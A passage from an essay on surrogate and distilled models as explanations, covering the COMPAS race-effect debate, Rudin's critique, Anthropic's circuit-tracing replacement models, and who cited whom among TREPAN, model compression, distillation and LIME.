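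They subtracted this curve from every score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the error only slightly, for example from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

However, a small change in error is not strong evidence of a small effect. Suppose two equally large groups differed by 0.2 points, and no other recorded variable explained the difference. Leaving group membership out of a model with an error of 0.562 would raise the error only to 0.571, about as much as Rudin and colleagues saw. For a young defendant, 0.2 points is equivalent to a difference of between three and four years in age.

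Rudin and colleagues' main criticism of ProPublica, that its regression wrongly assumed a linear effect of age, also needs correcting. ProPublica's published table uses three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker version of the criticism still holds. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle group, so the regression treats them as the same. On the curve that Rudin and colleagues estimated, a 27-year-old would score 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old. Some of ProPublica's race effect may therefore be an age effect.

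Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. The number of inputs is also disputed: they describe the score as based on 137 variables, but Northpointe, writing under the name equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 are not predictors of risk.

### The same outputs for different reasons

A surrogate can match its target's outputs and still give a wrong account of how the target produces them. Suppose a score labels everyone under 30 as high risk and everyone else as low risk. Groups A and B are the same size, and 80 per cent of group A is under 30, compared with 20 per cent of group B. The surrogate "high risk if in group A" agrees with the score on 80 per cent of people without using age. Adding other features correlated with age could bring its fidelity close to 100 per cent. A reader would then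 wrongly conclude that the score depends on group membership.

One membership query would expose the mistake. Changing only the group of a 25-year-old from group A changes the surrogate's prediction but not the score. Craven could have run such a query on any of his networks, but nobody outside Northpointe could run one on COMPAS. A fixed list of past outputs can't separate the effects of features that always vary together, however closely the surrogate matches that list.

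This doesn't matter if somebody only wants to know whether a score treats two groups differently, since the outputs are enough to show that. Tan and colleagues deliberately kept race in the mimic because a model that never sees race can still pick up bias from related features, such as income. But the mimic's use of race is not evidence that the score's formula contains race, and a defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know what the formula contains.

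Even unlimited queries reveal only which inputs affect the answer. If one program adds two numbers digit by digit and another looks up the sum in a table, they give the same answer on every input, so no pedagogical method could tell them apart.

### Rudin's objection and the replies to it

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) used these problems to make a general case against surrogates as explanations. Rudin argued that a surrogate that matched its target perfectly "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate is sometimes wrong. One with 90 per cent fidelity misdescribes the target on one case in ten, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has reason to distrust both models. Even a surrogate that is almost never wrong may use different features from the target. She proposed calling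 such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

She proposes using a readable model from the start instead. She says that on tabular data with meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones once the data are well prepared. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She also points out that a company can't easily charge for three rules, which gives it a reason to prefer a secret formula.

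The first part of Rudin's argument is correct that a perfect surrogate makes the original network unnecessary, but it leaves out how one might find such a surrogate. The one-line rule for Craven's five-input network is a perfect surrogate and much easier to read than the weights. Anyone who had the rule could discard the network, but they would first have to extract the rule from it, so extracting a surrogate is sometimes a way to get the readable model that Rudin recommends.

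An imperfect surrogate can also be useful if its errors are known. For any single case, a user can run both models and discard the explanation if they disagree. Craven found that his lift tree mostly erred where the two actions were almost equally good, and an anchor specifies which cases it covers. Bastani and colleagues used their tree to generate hypotheses about diabetes, then tested them on the forest, so the conclusion about nail infections doesn't depend on the tree being right everywhere. This answer works only for someone who can query the target, so Rudin's objection still holds for COMPAS.

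The other reply is that a good readable model may not exist. Bastani and colleagues say that using one often means sacrificing accuracy, which Rudin calls a myth if meant as a general rule. The evidence depends on the kind of data. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree made four times as many errors on digits as its teacher, which fits Rudin's view that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. She thinks some readability is possible there without losing accuracy. She also allows that some high-stakes problem might need a completely opaque model, though she had never found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Auditors also often can't choose which model is used. COMPAS was already in use, and a defendant couldn't learn how it worked by studying a better alternative.

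### Replacement models built from the inside

Examining the target network's internals is another way to learn the reasons for its outputs, and it can also make a surrogate easier to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is faster than any known method that learns trees from data or queries alone. The algorithm assumes that the network's internal activations already represent the tree's paths in a simple form.

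Nobody has a readable tree or rule list that closely approximates a language model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) built a stand-in from the model's own parts. In each layer of a language model, an *attention* step moves information between tokens, and a small network called a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then processes each token. Like Craven's hidden units, the units of an MLP are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which has millions of units called *features*. It extends the single-layer transcoders that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda described in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

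Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training has two aims, to reproduce the original MLP outputs and to keep most features at zero:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

where *y* is the output of the original MLP in layer ℓ, *ŷ* is the transcoder's version, *aᵢ* is the activation of feature *i*, and *Wᵢ* is the list of weights with which that feature writes its output. The numbers λ and *c* control how strongly training favours few active features. Only about a hundred are active for each token, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

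The result, called a *replacement model*, is a surrogate but not a pedagogical one, because it is trained on the target's internal activations and keeps the target's attention steps unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues measured its fidelity by the share of prompts on which its most likely next token matched the target's. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, matched on 50 per cent of prompts.

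That figure is not comparable with Craven's 90 per cent or more. The models choose from a large vocabulary instead of two classes, and the test excluded prompts on which the target was at least 80 per cent confident, which are probably the easiest to match. It also excluded every prompt the target got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the replacement model reproduces the target's mistakes, which Craven's trees often failed to do.

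Errors also build up from layer to layer. The transcoder learned from the target's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier errors have changed. Craven's lift tree would have had the same problem if it had controlled the lifts.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the target and add corrections for the transcoder's errors. If an MLP outputs 5.0 and the features add up to 4.2, the correction supplies the missing 0.8. The output then matches the target's exactly, but it would match even if the features were useless, because the corrections would supply everything. Perfect fidelity on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the features describe how the target works. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may use different mechanisms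 even when all their outputs agree.

The researchers test the mechanism by intervening in the target network. A graph of the local model shows which features influence which others and predicts the effect of suppressing one. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, showed one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although by the same logic the last digit should match that of 6+6, giving 92. Across prompts, they describe the results as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

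The graphs also leave things out. Pruning a graph to make it readable removes about 90 per cent of its nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't show why the model moved information from one token to another. When Anthropic released the tools, it said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes the software library, which its developers have tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

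## What the citations show about descent and reinvention

TREPAN, model compression, distillation and LIME all train a simple model on the answers of a complicated one. Their dates are consistent with a single line of descent, but the idea is simple enough that researchers could also have arrived at it separately. Reference lists give some evidence, suggesting that distillation descends from model compression, that LIME belongs to another line, and that there is little documented connection between either line and TREPAN.

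### Who cited whom

The table covers six well-known papers. One of them, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is a companion to the LIME paper and argues for explanation methods that work on any model. The columns show whether each paper cites TREPAN, Domingos's CMM and the 2006 model compression paper, and what it cites them for.

| Paper | TREPAN (1996) | CMM (1997) | Model compression (2006) |
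|---|---|---|---|
| Buciluǎ and colleagues, 2006 | in the reference list | in the reference list | – |
| Ba and Caruana, 2014 | no | no | yes, as the source of the method |
| Hinton and colleagues, 2015 | no | no | yes, as pioneering work |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME paper, 2016 | yes, as an example of a common approach | no | no |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, companion paper, 2016 | yes, twice, as an example | no | no |
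| Frosst and Hinton, 2017 | no | no | yes, for distillation |

The first row relies on a copy of the publisher's web page for the 2006 paper, which lists 19 references but not the passages that cite them.

After 2006, the papers on compression and distillation cite model compression but not TREPAN, and the two LIME papers do the opposite. None of the five later papers cites Domingos. Caruana co-wrote both the 2006 paper, which cites TREPAN, and the 2014 paper, which does not. Ribeiro and colleagues knew some of Caruana's work, because both of their papers cite his study of readable models for healthcare. They may have thought that model compression, as a method for saving memory, had little to do with explanation.

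A missing citation doesn't prove that the authors hadn't read the work. They may have forgotten it, thought it irrelevant, or kept the list short (Hinton and colleagues cite only nine works). Six famous papers also can't represent the whole literature.

### Debts that the authors acknowledge

The link between compression and distillation is the best documented. Ba and Caruana first explain that they are using the 2006 method, then describe their own changes to it. Hinton and colleagues credit Caruana's group with pioneering the strategy and say they are developing it further. They also credit the group with matching logits, but their references include only the 2006 paper and omit the 2014 paper in which Ba and Caruana made the case for it.

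Hinton and colleagues also provide direct evidence of independent work, which is rare because authors seldom have a reason to record what they had not read when they started. They write that they had "recently become aware" of a 2014 paper by Li and three co-authors, who had trained a small speech model on a larger one's probabilities.

It is harder to tell what Buciluǎ and colleagues took from the papers they cited. Their NBE generator very probably comes from a 2005 paper they cite by Lowd and Domingos, whose title is about naive Bayes models for probability estimation. The evidence that they borrowed from TREPAN is weaker, because RANDOM resembles TREPAN's default way of drawing inputs but is also about the simplest generator anyone could try. A shared peculiarity would be better evidence. For example, TREPAN's two moves for enlarging an m-of-n test would clearly come from ID2-of-3 even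 if Craven hadn't credited it.

The closest precedent in the list is *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers* (Zeng and Martinez, 2000), not TREPAN. Zeng and Martinez trained a neural network to approximate an ensemble, the same pairing of models as in the 2006 paper. None of the later papers in the table cites them either. The 2006 list also omits another close precedent, Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, although it includes two of Breiman's other papers.

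### What LIME took from TREPAN

The LIME paper mentions TREPAN as one of three examples of a "common approach", training a readable model on the original model's predictions. It takes a different approach, arguing that all three methods approximate the whole model, so their surrogates have trouble staying faithful near any one input.

Ribeiro and colleagues say that their experiments demonstrate this problem, but those experiments used the global surrogate from Baehrens and colleagues, not TREPAN. They also say that none of the earlier approaches explicitly allows for the limits of what people can take in, although the TREPAN paper they cite describes a limit on the number of tests.

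The companion paper places LIME more precisely, as a combination of two approaches. One learns a readable model from the target's predictions, and the paper gives TREPAN as an example. The other alters the inputs and observes how the target's predictions change, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. But TREPAN arguably combined the two as well, since it learned from the network's outputs on synthetic inputs.

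The argument for treating the target as a black box also has a precedent. Craven wrote in the abstract of his thesis that TREPAN can describe a trained network "or any other learned model". Ribeiro and colleagues made a much fuller case in 2016, arguing that a team can replace its model without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and can compare two very different models in the same terms. They illustrated the comparison with the sentence "This is not bad." and two classifiers, one based on single words and the other a neural network that used numerical representations of sentences. LIME explained both by giving weights to words, and "not" and "bad" both counted as positive only for the neural network.

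Ribeiro and colleagues knew about TREPAN but used it mainly as a contrast. Nothing in the two papers shows that they built on its details, and their mistake about the size limit suggests that they didn't study them closely.

### A second tree from a neural network

Frosst and Hinton's paper is the strongest candidate for reinvention. It describes training a tree to mimic a network as part of a novel way to get a model that generalises well and can be explained. It points out that the network could label extra data for the tree, and that a generative model might supply synthetic inputs if no unlabelled data exist. TREPAN had already used a network to label synthetic inputs for a tree in 1996, though with a much cruder generator. None of Frosst and Hinton's 16 references is to TREPAN.

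They do cite the LIME paper and the 2006 compression paper, both of which cite TREPAN, so they could have found it through either paper's references. They may not have followed those references, or they may have known TREPAN and considered their tree too different to need the comparison.

The tree itself does come from the 1990s, but from another part of the field. Frosst and Hinton describe it as a version of the *hierarchical mixture of experts*, which Jordan and Jacobs published in 1994. In that design, a tree of soft decisions divides the inputs among several small models. Frosst and Hinton replaced each small model with a fixed list of class probabilities. They seem to have reinvented TREPAN's general plan while basing their surrogate on this other work.

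### From oracle to surrogate

Each group also had its own words for the two models and for what it did with them:

| Paper | The complex model | The simple model | The procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik, 1996 | trained network | decision tree | extracting, using queries |
| Buciluǎ and colleagues, 2006 | ensemble | smaller, faster model | compressing |
| Ba and Caruana, 2014 | teacher | student, mimic model | mimicking |
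| Hinton and colleagues, 2015 | cumbersome model | distilled model | distillation |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME paper, 2016 | original model, black box | explanation | explaining, approximating |

Almost everyone who works on distillation now calls the models teacher and student, but the paper that gave distillation its name doesn't use those terms for them. Laugel and colleagues used "surrogate" in the title of their 2018 paper on locality, although it isn't the LIME paper's usual term for its simple models.

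The difference in vocabulary may help to explain the missing citations. Someone searching for "distillation" or "student" in 2015 would not have found papers about querying an oracle to extract rules. The words also reflect different aims. "Extraction" suggests that the network contains something worth reading, while "compression" suggests that it is too big. A "teacher" is supposed to know the right answers, so it is natural to judge the student by its accuracy and easy to forget to check whether it agrees with the teacher.

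In 2015, Papamakarios proposed using "knowledge distillation" for work also called model compression, mimicking models, teacher–student models and "compact approximations". The term "compact approximations" comes from a 2005 paper by Snelson and Ghahramani on Bayesian prediction. Such predictions often average over a large set of sampled parameter values, which takes a lot of storage and is slow to use. Snelson and Ghahramani replaced the samples with a compact approximation that gives similar predictions. Their paper came out a year before the model compression paper, which doesn't cite it.

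### Schmidhuber's claim

Schmidhuber (2019) claims in *Deep Learning*, an essay he has revised several times, that his group published network distillation in 1991. akmaier dates the idea in *Five Months in Munich* to a technical report of 30 April 1991, three years before Craven and Shavlik's first learning method for rule extraction.

The 1991 system was a stack of *recurrent* networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps. Each network was trained to predict its next input and passed only the inputs it failed to predict to the next level. A higher network, the "chunker", therefore received a much shorter sequence, in which events that had been far apart were close together. Schmidhuber then trained a lower network, the "automatiser", to imitate the chunker, so that one network could do the work of the whole stack. He also kept retraining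 it on what it had already learned so that it wouldn't forget. In his earlier account, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), the lower network learns to imitate the hidden units of the higher one.

This has the central feature of distillation, a trained network that supplies the training targets for another. It may even include a form of soft targets. Schmidhuber describes the teacher as predicting "conditional expectations" of the data. If a certain symbol comes next 30 per cent of the time, the expected value of a 0-or-1 label for it is 0.3, which is also the ideal soft target at a temperature of 1. ("Teacher" and "student" are his later terms. At the time he wrote of "collapsing" or "compressing" one network into another.)

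Schmidhuber, though, wanted a network to learn connections across long delays, which ordinary training could not manage then. He wasn't trying to make a finished model small enough to run on a telephone or simple enough to read. Imitating hidden units also requires access to the teacher's internals, so his version would not work on an ensemble of unrelated models or on any system that returns only its outputs. His description has no equivalent of raising the temperature or choosing which inputs to query.

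The 1991 work is a precedent, and a history of the idea should include it. But none of the six papers in the first table cites it, so they provide no evidence that anyone developed compression or distillation from it. akmaier places it in the "ancestry" of distillation, and Schmidhuber says that DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, used the 1991 procedure. Both confuse being first with being the source. DeepSeek's developers could have learned about distillation from the 2015 paper or any of the thousands that followed it.

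According to akmaier, Schmidhuber holds that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it. That seems fair, and it doesn't require the populariser to have read the inventor's work.

### Teachers and students in physics

Statistical physicists who study learning have also used the words "teacher" and "student" since around 1990. In one of their simplest models, the teacher is a single unit with fixed random weights, which outputs yes or no depending on the sign of its weighted sum. It labels random inputs, and a student unit of the same kind learns from the labels. If the inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, the two units disagree with probability

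$$1 - F = \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

where θ is the angle between their lists of weights. At an angle of 18 degrees, they disagree on 10 per cent of inputs. The teacher defines the right answer in this model, so accuracy and fidelity are the same number.

In the physicists' work, as in distillation, one network labels inputs for another, and researchers measure how well the two agree over a stated distribution. But the physicists' teacher represents an unknown rule, so that they can calculate how many examples a student needs to find it. The teacher has not learned from data, and nobody wants to shrink it or understand it. The compression and distillation papers in the first table don't cite this work. The shared words are weak evidence of descent, since "teacher" is an obvious name for a source of right answers. The two subjects have since come closer, and Behrens and Zdeborová's 2025 experiments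 with linear teachers use a similar setup to study distillation.

### Lines that later authors drew

In 2018, Liu and colleagues listed TREPAN beside Frosst and Hinton's soft tree as two cases of using a computationally intensive teacher to train a decision tree that needs little computation. This reconnected TREPAN with compression but changed its purpose. Craven and Shavlik wanted a tree that people could read, and they hardly cared how much computation it took to run.

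In the same introduction, Liu and colleagues trace the use of synthetic inputs to "the pioneering work" of 2006. But TREPAN, which they cite in the previous paragraph, had used them ten years earlier. They apparently remembered TREPAN as a tree trained by a network and overlooked how it chose its queries.

Their grouping is reasonable as a classification, because the two methods resemble each other. It would be a mistake to read it as history, since it could suggest that TREPAN was an early attempt at compression and that Frosst and Hinton were improving on it. Frosst and Hinton's references lead back to distillation and mixtures of experts.
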